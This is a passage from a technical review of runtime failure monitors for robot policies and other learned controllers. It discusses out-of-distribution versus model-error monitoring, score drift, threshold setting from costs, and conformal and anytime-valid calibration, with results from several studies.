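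The rough score on its own had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 for single steps with π₀-FAST, but only 0.34 to 0.42 with π₀, which is worse than chance. The different ways the policies fail, which Ma and colleagues describe, probably explain the difference. π₀-FAST tends to swing the arm about, which produces large and inconsistent movements. π₀ tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp, and its plans can stay small and consistent while it does so. A monitor that raises an alarm at wild movements would therefore suit π₀-FAST, but with π₀ it would go off more readily when the arm was working properly than when it was failing.

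## When an unusual reading is harmless

An alarm about the orange tablecloth from the first section is a false warning of failure, even though the image is unusual. How often such false alarms occur depends on how often unusual inputs lead to failure and on whether the monitor considers the context of each reading.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Monitors of unusual inputs rest on the assumption that a model does well on data like its training data and badly on everything else. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption on image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. They distinguish two sets of inputs. The in-distribution set contains everything drawn from the same source as the training data, whichever model someone trains on it. The model's scope contains only the inputs that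 one particular model gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. Retraining the model changes its scope but not the in-distribution set.

A model's scope, meaning the inputs it handles correctly, also has a clearer boundary than the set of inputs that are "like the training data". One classifier in the study got 93.7% of ordinary test pictures right. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the pictures, its accuracy dropped to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as they raised the brightness factor from two to four. Nobody can say at which factor the pictures stopped resembling the training data, but anyone with the correct labels can check which answers were wrong.

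The main experiment paired each of three standard collections of small images (two of everyday objects and animals, one of house numbers) with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained categories the classifier had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are slight changes designed to make a network fail. This gave 27 data sets and, with two network designs, 54 tests.

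The researchers first simulated a detector that flags every unusual image and no ordinary ones. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew which images were unusual. On images from new categories, every alarm marked a real classifier error, because the right answer was not among the classifier's options. Even there, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. On altered images and attacks, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

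Based on the brightness figures, the classifier would mislabel 630 of 10,000 ordinary pictures and 4,480 of the same pictures brightened by a factor of three. The perfect detector, which rejects every brightened picture and accepts every ordinary one, would catch 4,480 of these 5,110 errors, or 88%. But 55% of its alarms would be for pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors twice, by how well they picked out unusual images and by how well they picked out wrong answers. The rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's activations on training images and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching unusual images. An engineer who chose a monitor by the usual OOD test could therefore have picked the wrong one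 for preventing errors. (The other five monitors need a threshold, and the study gave each one the threshold with the best balance of precision and misses. An engineer would have to set it without knowing the answers.)

The distinction also suggests a small improvement to Outside-the-Box, which is to fit its boxes only to correctly classified training images. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the activations from such images tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Leaving out misclassified images when fitting a simple version of the method raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with precision almost unchanged at 68%.

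### Three monitors for one runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the distinction to aircraft landing, where a network has to find the runway in a camera image. They add a third target, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. Their setup has a separate monitor for each target:

- The operating-domain monitor ignores the image. It checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and with at most 10 degrees of roll.
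- The OOD monitor computes four simple properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (here a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of them is extreme by the standard of the training images.
- The model-error monitor draws boxes around the activations in the network's last layer, using only correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

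The monitors work in series, so an image has to pass all three. Dario and colleagues trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The error rate was 20.2%. The first three columns give shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

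| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Operating domain and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Operating domain and model error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
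| OOD and model error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, more than twice as many as any one of them. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But rejecting more images at random would also catch more errors, and 20% of the images rejected that way would be errors. The operating-domain and OOD monitors did only slightly better than that, and with about 450 and 420 rejected images, the difference could be due to chance. Only the model-error monitor was clearly better than chance. Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors amounting to 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 8.2%.

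The operating-domain monitor is still useful. An aircraft outside the approach limits is being used in a way its engineers never approved, even if the network locates the runway. An alarm correctly indicates this unapproved use, but it isn't evidence that the network is wrong.

Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. They left the position data unchanged, so only the two image-based monitors could react. The table gives shares of all images.

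| Images | Errors | OOD monitor rejects: errors / good images | Model-error monitor rejects: errors / good images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% / 58.7% | 5.7% / 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

Medium fog raised the error rate by only six percentage points, but the OOD monitor rejected 79% of the foggy images. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the monitor rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for uncorrupted images. Fog changes the four properties a lot and the network's answers only a little, while this blur does the opposite.

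The model-error monitor did better on clean images, but caught only about one error in seventeen under the strongest noise. It depends on the network's own activations, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing clearly unusual images first. They accept a high rejection rate for corruptions that are rare in practice, but conclude that the monitors still reject too many good images for a safety-critical system.

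Any one of these monitors can reject an image, so each added monitor brings more false alarms. FIPER's rule from the previous section reduces false alarms by requiring two high scores at once.

(The term "out of model scope" has since acquired another meaning. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use it for images in which the network's internal features show no sign of a runway. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of 512 features, on a test in which they had cropped the runway out of the failing images.)

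### The same view by day and by night

An error in one component may not matter to the whole system either. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, studied a simulated light aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres a second. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a wing camera how far the aircraft is from the centreline, $\hat p$, and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction, $\hat\theta$. A simple controller then sets the rate of turn:

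$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta)$$

Gupta and colleagues labelled an image as anomalous if the aircraft, starting from where the image was taken, would leave the runway within eight seconds. To find these places, they divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million points, rendered the camera's view at each one and computed where the controller would steer. They repeated this for three runways, at 9 am and 9 pm, under clear and overcast skies. They then trained a second network to recognise anomalous images directly, using 20,000 images from each of the 12 combinations.

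By day, a view from near the edge of the runway was often anomalous, because TaxiNet misjudged the aircraft's position there and steered it off the runway. At night, the runway lights gave TaxiNet a better reference, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same place. The trained detector flagged the daytime view and accepted the night-time one. The evidence is one illustrated pair of images, which shows that the effect exists but not how often the detector is right. Because of this effect, an alarm that went off at a set distance from the centreline would be too strict at night or too lenient by day.

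TaxiNet's error didn't reliably predict the result of the eight-second test. From some starting points the aircraft stayed on the runway even though the estimate was far off, and from others it ran off even though the estimate was nearly right. The direction of the error probably matters. If TaxiNet places the aircraft further from the centreline than it is, the formula makes it turn back more sharply, which may do no harm. Close to the runway's edge, a smaller error in the other direction can make the turn too weak. Changing the error limit didn't solve the problem.

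Disagreement between five copies of TaxiNet was no better as a warning sign. The copies disagreed in some places where the aircraft was safe, and gave the same wrong answer in some places where it was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues tested the detector at 5 pm, a time of day absent from its training data, on the three training runways and at two new airports. It caught 90% to 97% of the anomalous images and classified 90% to 98% of all images correctly. Most mistakes occurred near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting points, where almost identical images can lead to different outcomes. The detector also performed poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which caused TaxiNet to make errors but appeared on none of the training runways. When the aircraft slowed slightly at each alarm, the share of starting points from which it left the runway fell from 25.8% to 18.2% in one test condition.

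### Scores that rise without a fault

Circumstances also change within a single attempt. While the arm reaches across an empty table, its next position is easy to predict. When its fingers close on a mug, slight differences in grip lead to different movements, so the prediction error rises even though nothing is wrong. Researchers use the term "score drift" for this kind of trend over a fault-free episode.

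Drift can make a useless monitor look excellent. A common test starts a fault partway through an episode and checks whether scores are higher afterwards than before. Suppose a healthy arm scores about 0.2 in the first third of every episode and about 0.5 afterwards. If a fault starts about a third of the way through and doesn't affect the score, nearly every score after it is still higher than nearly every score before it, so AUROC is close to 1.

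Mittag and colleagues measured how much detector scores drift over a flight in OOD-RL-Bench, their benchmark with the simulated lunar lander. They ran the detectors on fault-free flights but labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty. A score without drift would have an AUROC of 0.5. Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast similar trajectories separate, reached 0.81, and five of the other seven detectors reached between 0.64 and 0.68. The density estimate reached only 0.38 because its score tends to fall during a normal flight, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look worse than it is.

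To remove the drift, they pair each faulty flight with a clean twin, which has the same random seed and no fault. They compare the faulty flight's scores after the onset with the twin's scores from the same steps. In the arm example, both sets of scores are about 0.5, and AUROC falls to 0.5, as it should for a fault that the monitor can't detect.

Averaged over nine faults, this changed the results as follows:

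| Detector | Before and after the onset | Against a clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.539 |

The two detectors score almost equally well on the usual test, but against the twin, one keeps most of its advantage over chance while the other loses nearly all of it. Subtracting the drift measured on clean flights would be a cruder correction. It would leave the prediction error with an AUROC below 0.8, because the effects of drift and of a real fault on that measure are not additive.

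The twin is compared with the faulty flight at the same point in time, even if the two are in different situations. If a stuck engine keeps the lander in the air while the twin is already on the ground, the comparison includes the difference between flying and standing. Mittag and colleagues accept this because the delay is a consequence of the fault. But a detector can then score well by reacting to the stage of the flight. The method also needs a simulator that can repeat an episode exactly, so a real robot has no perfect twin.

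A second study by the same group suggests the problem is widespread. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: the lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and set the strength of the faults before running any detector. When they put false fault labels on clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors "detected" these nonexistent faults at a statistically significant level. The eight included an ensemble's prediction error, the cumulative-sum test and ACTI, the detector the study introduces.

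With clean twins, all fifteen detectors still distinguished real faults from normal running, but some differences between detectors shrank. Including the agent's actions in the model seemed to improve AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no twins, but the improvement was 0.010 with twins and ten policies per environment.

### When the clock does all the work

Elapsed time also distorts tests that compare whole episodes, as in the invented clock example in the first section. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested such a clock on LIBERO-Spatial, a group of LIBERO tasks, with a VLA called SmolVLA. An alarm based on elapsed time alone flagged every failure, with false alarms in 10.1% of the successful episodes. Many of the learned monitors in the previous section would compare poorly with that result, although the clock uses no information about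 the robot.

When Jadhav and colleagues cut every episode to the length of the shortest success at its task, much as Gu and colleagues did in their tests of SAFE, the clock's AUROC fell to exactly 0.500. It was also 0.500 on recorded runs of real robot arms with four different VLAs. Jadhav's team compares failures only with successes at the same task, so a monitor can't raise its score by recognising which tasks are hard.

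The cut can remove a failure from the test. If the quickest success takes 100 steps and an arm drops its mug at step 150, the test excludes the monitor's response to the drop. A low AUROC after the cut can therefore mean that the monitor relied on elapsed time, or that the failures in that task begin late. To tell these apart, someone has to mark when each failure began.

### Adjusting for phase and mode

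A monitor in use has no clean twin, but it can compare each score with what is normal at that point in the task. ACTI does this with a profile from clean episodes, which gives the average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the raw score $i_t$ at every step:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

Suppose the arm's raw score is 0.5. If normal scores at that step average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $z_t = 6$, which is extreme. If they average 0.5 instead, then $z_t = 0$.

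The raw score in ACTI comes from two models. One estimates how likely the next state is, given the current state and the action, and the other how likely the current state is, given the next one and the action:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Mittag and colleagues hoped that a movement that is hard to predict for harmless reasons would be hard to predict in both directions, so that the difficulty would cancel out. Across four types of fault, the full detector had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the ensemble's prediction error. But a version with only the forward model did just as well and raised the alarm about two steps earlier, and they recommend that version. The adjustment for the time step may already have removed most of the harmless difficulty.

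They measured the value of this adjustment by replacing the step-by-step profile with one average and one standard deviation for the whole episode. The profile improved AUROC by only 0.009, but it made the alarm go off about 16 steps earlier. AUROC improved less because the comparison with twins already controls for most of the drift. The alarm depends on a threshold, and a single threshold high enough for the noisiest part of the episode is too high for the rest. Changing the threshold during the episode can have the same effect as adjusting the score. The delays in this study look shorter than they would in practice because the threshold allowed alarms on about 5% of clean steps. At that rate, an alarm that went off at random would come about 20 steps after a fault on average.

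Each adjustment needs its own data. ACTI's profile came from 20 clean episodes per policy, so each $\sigma(t)$ is estimated from 20 values. If the scores are normally distributed, such an estimate is typically off by about 16%. Separate profiles for day and night, or for five kinds of mug, would divide the same episodes into smaller groups.

The step number is also only a rough guide to the phase of a task. If somebody leaves the mug further away than usual, the arm may still be reaching at a step where the profile is based on grasping. Engineers can instead work out the phase from the gripper's state, or the operating mode from a light sensor or a clock, but the monitor then depends on identifying the phase or mode correctly.

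Suppose healthy scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05 while the arm reaches, and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 while it grasps. Thresholds three standard deviations above the average are 0.35 for reaching and 0.8 for grasping. A fault during the reach raises the average score there to 0.5. If all scores are normally distributed, the chance of an alarm at one step is:

| What the arm is doing | Phase identified correctly | Phase confused with the other |
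|---|---|---|
| Healthy reach | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Healthy grasp | 0.1% | 93% |
| Faulty reach | 99.9% | almost 0 |

A monitor with a single threshold for all phases would need that threshold to be about 0.8 to avoid false alarms during the grasp, and it would then miss the fault during the reach. Mistaking a reach for a grasp therefore only loses the benefit of adjusting the threshold by phase, but mistaking a grasp for a reach makes the monitor worse than it would be with no adjustment. If the second mistake happens in 2% of healthy grasping steps, the false alarm rate during the grasp rises from 0.1% to 2%.

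Misreadings are most dangerous when the fault itself causes them. For example, a taxiing aircraft's monitor might allow positions closer to the runway's edge at night and infer the time of day from the brightness of the image. If a failing camera darkened the picture at noon, the monitor would switch to its night-time limit, even though there would be no runway lights to help TaxiNet. A clock would prevent this mistake, but the monitor could still wrongly assume that the lights were on during a power cut. When the clock and the image brightness conflict, the monitor can use the stricter daytime limit, though this would cause some needless stops after dark.

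## How the threshold is set

Engineers must choose a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. If the score is a calibrated probability of failure, they can calculate the best threshold from how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed failure. If the score is something else, such as a prediction error, they usually record successful episodes and choose a threshold that few of those episodes exceed.

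### A threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the robot arm will drop its mug, and suppose that stopping the arm always prevents the drop. A needless stop costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and a drop that the monitor misses costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

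$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed fault and a needless stop are equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability of a fault. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. As Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, it can be best to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. Only the ratio matters, so engineers can decide how many needless stops would be as bad as one broken mug without putting a price on the mug.

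*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives a version of the rule that accounts for the time a stop takes even when it is needed. In this version, $C_{\text{false}}$ is the extra cost of an alarm when nothing is wrong, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the extra cost of no alarm when something is. If every stop costs 1 and a broken mug costs 100, these extra costs are 1 and 99, and the threshold is again 1%. The paper applies the rule to a detector for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold for the same detector falls from 38% to 22%.

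### The smoke detector principle

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why panic, coughing and vomiting so often occur when there is no danger. Suppose an animal hears a noise that may come from a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Household smoke detectors work on this principle too, because a false alarm over burnt toast does far less harm than a missed fire.

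At most 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms. Nesse concludes that the share will be 99%, but that would be true only if every noise were right at the threshold. Louder noises mean a higher chance of a lion, so the actual share depends on how often the noises are louder than that.

Take a monitor whose peak score in successful episodes follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while failed episodes have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. One episode in 100 fails. The best threshold is the score $x$ at which

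$$\frac{f_{\text{fail}}(x)}{f_{\text{success}}(x)} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $f_{\text{fail}}$ and $f_{\text{success}}$ are the two distributions and $\pi$ is the share of episodes that fail. With costs of 1 and 99 the right side is $99/99 = 1$, which gives a threshold of 1.5. With equal costs it is 99, which gives 3.03.

| In 1,000 episodes, 10 of which fail | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 3.03 |
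|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| False alarms | 66 | 1.2 |
| Precision | 12% | 80% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 99 and a false alarm 1 | 132 | 509 |

Raising the threshold increases the share of correct alarms from 12% to 80%, but it almost quadruples the total cost. False alarms alone are therefore not enough to judge the monitor's reliability at the lower threshold.

Low precision is therefore weak evidence against a monitor. A better test is whether its precision exceeds the threshold probability, which is 1% here. If fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, the needless stops do more harm than the drops they prevent, and the household is better off without the monitor. Testers can also check whether the arm fails in about 1% of the episodes in which the calibrated reading is 1%. Without such checks, people could use the smoke detector principle to excuse any monitor that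 gives too many alarms. Even under this principle, false alarms are undesirable. Nesse notes that better information reduces them without making the animal less safe, and a better score would do the same for a robot.

An error in the assumed failure rate also changes the threshold. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum post that works through a similar model, compares the effects of underestimating and overestimating the odds of a disaster by a factor of 20. Underestimating them can do much more harm, especially if the disaster is rare and very bad, because the monitor may then let most of the disasters happen. Overestimating them causes at most one needless response per episode.

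### Imperfect and repeated responses

The rule assumes the response works. Nesse's more general version, printed in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), is to respond whenever the response does less harm than it is expected to prevent. If stopping the arm loses 1 point and saves a 100-point mug only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%. If stopping makes matters worse, as it might when a full mug of coffee is already tilted, an alarm that stops the arm isn't justified, however likely a failure is.

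It also assumes that each decision stands alone. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, model an animal that repeatedly decides whether to feed or flee. It uses one unit of energy per step and gains two by feeding. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present, and it can reproduce once it has stored ten units. Under the single-decision rule, it should flee more readily when predators are more common. But in the model, the best threshold rises as the chance of a predator goes from 5% to 20%, so the animal should flee less readily. This is because fleeing uses energy, which the animal must replace by feeding later, when the danger is just as great.

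A delivery drone that hovers at every alarm has a similar problem, because hovering drains the battery and the wind may be just as strong afterwards. The usual result holds again if the danger is likely to pass soon or if waiting uses no reserves. The simple rule therefore suits a kitchen arm that plugs into the wall better than it suits the drone.

### Calibrating on successful episodes

When a score ranks episodes well but is poorly calibrated, Elkan advises experimenting to find the threshold that corresponds to the desired probability. This requires a fair number of failed episodes, which many robotics teams don't have. Conformal calibration needs only successful episodes.

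Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it on a surgical robot that had learned four tasks from demonstrations. In simulation it picked up a needle and put a ring over a post, and on real hardware it pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a small tube called a shunt. The alarm score came from a world model trained on successful demonstrations. It measured how untypical the current camera view was, given the views just before it and the robot's commands. A camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera each had their own score and threshold. For each task, they set the threshold as follows:

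1. They recorded $N = 19$ successful episodes of the policy.
2. They computed the score throughout each episode and kept only its highest value, the peak.
3. They sorted the 19 peaks from lowest to highest.
4. They chose a target false alarm rate of $\alpha = 5\%$ and took the peak at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$, which is the largest.

In use, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds this value. If a new successful episode resembles the 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The new episode causes a false alarm only if its peak is the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. Nineteen is the smallest number of episodes that allows a 5% target, since 18 would give 1 in 19, or 5.3%. With 99 episodes, the threshold would be the fifth-largest peak, and one odd episode would affect it less.

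The monitor's test set contained 320 failed and 80 successful episodes, none of which had been used for calibration. A failure counted as detected if the alarm came after the failure began and before the episode ended.

| | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 306 of 320 (95.6%) | 148 of 320 (46.2%) |
| False alarms in successful episodes | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Failures detected with the threshold chosen afterwards | 96.9% | 48.8% |

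For the last row, Huang and colleagues used the test results themselves to pick a threshold for each task that allowed 5% false alarms. This barely improved detection, so 19 episodes were enough to find a good threshold, and the fixed camera's poor result must come from its score. The monitor missed all 20 insecure grasps of the needle with the fixed camera but caught 18 with the wrist camera, which is much closer to the instrument's tip.

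The researchers provoked most of the failures, 230 in all, for instance by opening the gripper or distorting the robot's movements. The wrist-camera monitor detected 98.7% of these. It detected 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced without interference, and that figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

### What the guarantee covers

The calibration guarantees that a new successful episode has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, if it resembles the calibration episodes. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the episodes carries no information. The calibration does not limit the miss rate. Huang and colleagues also tried a score based on the spread of the world model's predictions. With the fixed camera and the same calibration, it gave one false alarm in 80 successful episodes, which is consistent with the guarantee, but detected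 only 5 of the 320 failures.

Engineers can instead bound the miss rate by calibrating on failed episodes rather than successful ones, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) note in *E-valuator*. They then need enough failures, and future failures have to resemble them.

The bound also does not apply to each condition separately. Suppose 90% of a kitchen arm's successful episodes happen by day, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and the other 10% happen at night, with a rate of 41%. The overall rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 41\% = 5\%$, so the threshold meets its target despite the frequent false alarms at night. Huang and colleagues calibrated each task separately, which gives each task its own bound. Even so, both of the wrist camera's false alarms came from the 20 successful ring episodes. This could easily be chance, because a true rate of 5% would produce two or more false alarms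 in 20 episodes about a quarter of the time.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes the engineers could have recorded. The one set they use may contain unusually calm episodes. If a share $x$ of all successful episodes peaks above some level, the chance that none of the 19 does is $(1-x)^{19}$. The chance that the threshold's real false alarm rate exceeds 5% is therefore $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% is 14%.

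Sadhuka and colleagues provide a stricter guarantee for the one threshold in use. Their monitor watches language-model agents, and a separate verifier model scores every action. Like Huang and colleagues, they set the threshold from the peaks of successful runs, but they choose its position so that the real false alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. This requires at least

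$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log (1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs. For $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$ that is 59, about three times as many as the surgical study used per task. With fewer runs, their procedure sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. That satisfies the guarantee, but the monitor misses everything.

How monitors are combined also affects the bound on false alarms. If either of two cameras can raise the alarm and each has a 5% bound, the combined false alarm rate can be as high as 10%. A monitor that requires two high scores at once, such as FIPER, keeps the bound of a single score.

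### Bands that change during the episode

Conformal calibration can also produce a time-varying band, which is a threshold that changes during the episode. Römer and colleagues use this for both of FIPER's scores. They split the successful episodes into two groups, using the first to find the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and the second to find how far above that average the threshold has to be.

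The band can also be wider where normal scores vary more. Let $\sigma_t$ be the typical spread at step $t$. For each episode in the second group, engineers find the largest standardised excess, $\max_t\,(s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, and then treat these values like the 19 peaks. If the conformal procedure gives a value of $q$, the threshold at step $t$ is

$$\theta_t = \mu_t + q\,\sigma_t$$

The guarantee still covers the whole episode, because each episode contributes its single worst moment.

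In the surgical study, replacing a constant threshold with a band raised the fixed camera's detection rate only slightly, from 46.2% to 50.6%, and raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 5%. With the wrist camera, the band lowered detection from 95.6% to 87.5% but eliminated the two false alarms. For action-chunk entropy, a constant threshold detected 29.4% of the failures without a false alarm, while a band detected 10.0% and gave false alarms in 17.5% of the successful episodes, more than three times the target. A band is therefore not a safe default, although one made STAC's alarms much earlier in tests by Xu and colleagues.

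### Checking at every step

A threshold that a healthy arm exceeds at only 5% of steps can give false alarms in far more than 5% of episodes, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. Setting the threshold from the peak signal in each recorded episode solves this if new episodes last about as long as the recorded ones. Longer episodes have more chances to exceed the same threshold.

Anytime-valid tests keep their false alarm bound however long the episode lasts and however often somebody checks. They work like a gambler's account in a fair casino. The account starts at $M_0 = 1$, and at every step the monitor multiplies it by a factor $E_t$:

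$$M_t = E_1 \times E_2 \times \dots \times E_t$$

The factor is above 1 if the latest reading suggests a problem and below 1 if it does not. The monitor must choose its bets so that, when nothing is wrong, the factor averages at most 1 given everything observed so far. It raises the alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% target.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the chance of ever reaching that level to $\alpha$. To see why, suppose a gambler enters a fair casino with 1 euro and goes home on reaching 20. If that happened with probability $q$, the gambler would take home at least $20q$ euros on average. Because the games are fair, that average can't exceed 1 euro, so $q$ can't exceed 1 in 20.

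Sadhuka and colleagues define the account as the probability of the scores so far in a failing run divided by their probability in a successful one. They estimate this ratio with a classifier. If 20% of runs fail, and the classifier puts the chance of failure at 80% after the third action, the odds of failure have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, so $M_3 = 16$. Because the ratio is an estimate, the 1-in-20 argument no longer strictly applies, so they set the threshold from recorded runs instead of using 20.

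### Auditing a safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use such a test to check a learned safety guarantee while the machine runs. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the machine's state. It is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average it does not rise from one step to the next. By the casino argument, a machine that starts at $B = 0.03$ then has at most a 3% chance of ever leaving the safe region. But a $B$ learned from data may be wrong, or conditions may change. The monitor therefore bets that $B$ is drifting upwards:

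$$E_{t+1} = 1 + \lambda_t\,\big(B_{t+1} - B_t\big)$$

The monitor sets the size of its bet, $\lambda_t$, before the next reading arrives. With $\lambda_t = 5$, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the account by 1.1, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. A rise followed by an equal fall leaves the account at 0.99 of its earlier value, while repeated rises compound. The monitor raises its bet when the recent trend is upward and stops betting when it is downward.

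Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated systems with $\alpha = 5\%$, running 1,000 episodes of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. In two systems the certificate was valid, and the highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% in one and zero in the other. In two more the certificate was invalid, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states in one and 79% in the other. A simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when $B$ reaches 20 times its starting value, also stayed within its 5% bound when the certificate was valid, with a false alarm rate of at most 4.8%. When the certificate was invalid, however, its alarm rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of the starting states.

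An alarm here means the certificate no longer fits the machine's behaviour, not necessarily that the machine is in danger. In one of the invalid cases, a stricter version of the monitor raised alarms in 47% of episodes, although the system never left its safe region.

They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by the VLA π₀.₅. They ran three household tasks with six kinds of fault, such as rotated movement commands or a force pushing the hand, for 180 faulty episodes in all. An episode counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. At an alarm, the robot locked its joints. The target was $\alpha = 10\%$, so the standard threshold was 10, but Cao and colleagues also varied the threshold over the episode:

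| Threshold for $M_t$ | Bound on false alarms per episode | Unsafe episodes, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 83 |
| Falls from about 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Rises from about 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |

The last version prevented the most exits, but its low early threshold weakens the guarantee. In this test, the monitor raised no alarms in fault-free episodes. It raised alarms in 137 of the 180 faulty episodes, and in at least 54 of those the arm would have stayed inside the box without a stop. The stops had little effect on task completion here, since the arm completed its task in only 12 faulty episodes without the monitor and in 10 with it. In some of the remaining unsafe episodes, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

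The bound is guaranteed only if each bet is fair given everything observed so far. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a counterexample, using a test of whether an agent succeeds in more than half its missions. The account grows by a factor of 1.5 after a success and halves after a failure. Suppose one coin toss decides all the missions. Each mission has a 50% chance of success, so the agent doesn't meet the standard. But if the coin lands heads, every mission succeeds, and the bets after the first are no longer fair because their outcome is certain. Eight successes bring the account to $1.5^8$, or about 25.6, and the agent passes. The test is therefore wrong half the time, despite its nominal 5% error rate.

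Cao and colleagues restart the account at 1 in every episode, so false alarms can still add up over many episodes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 episodes below 5%, they would have to use $\alpha = 0.05\%$ in each, which would raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000 and delay detection.

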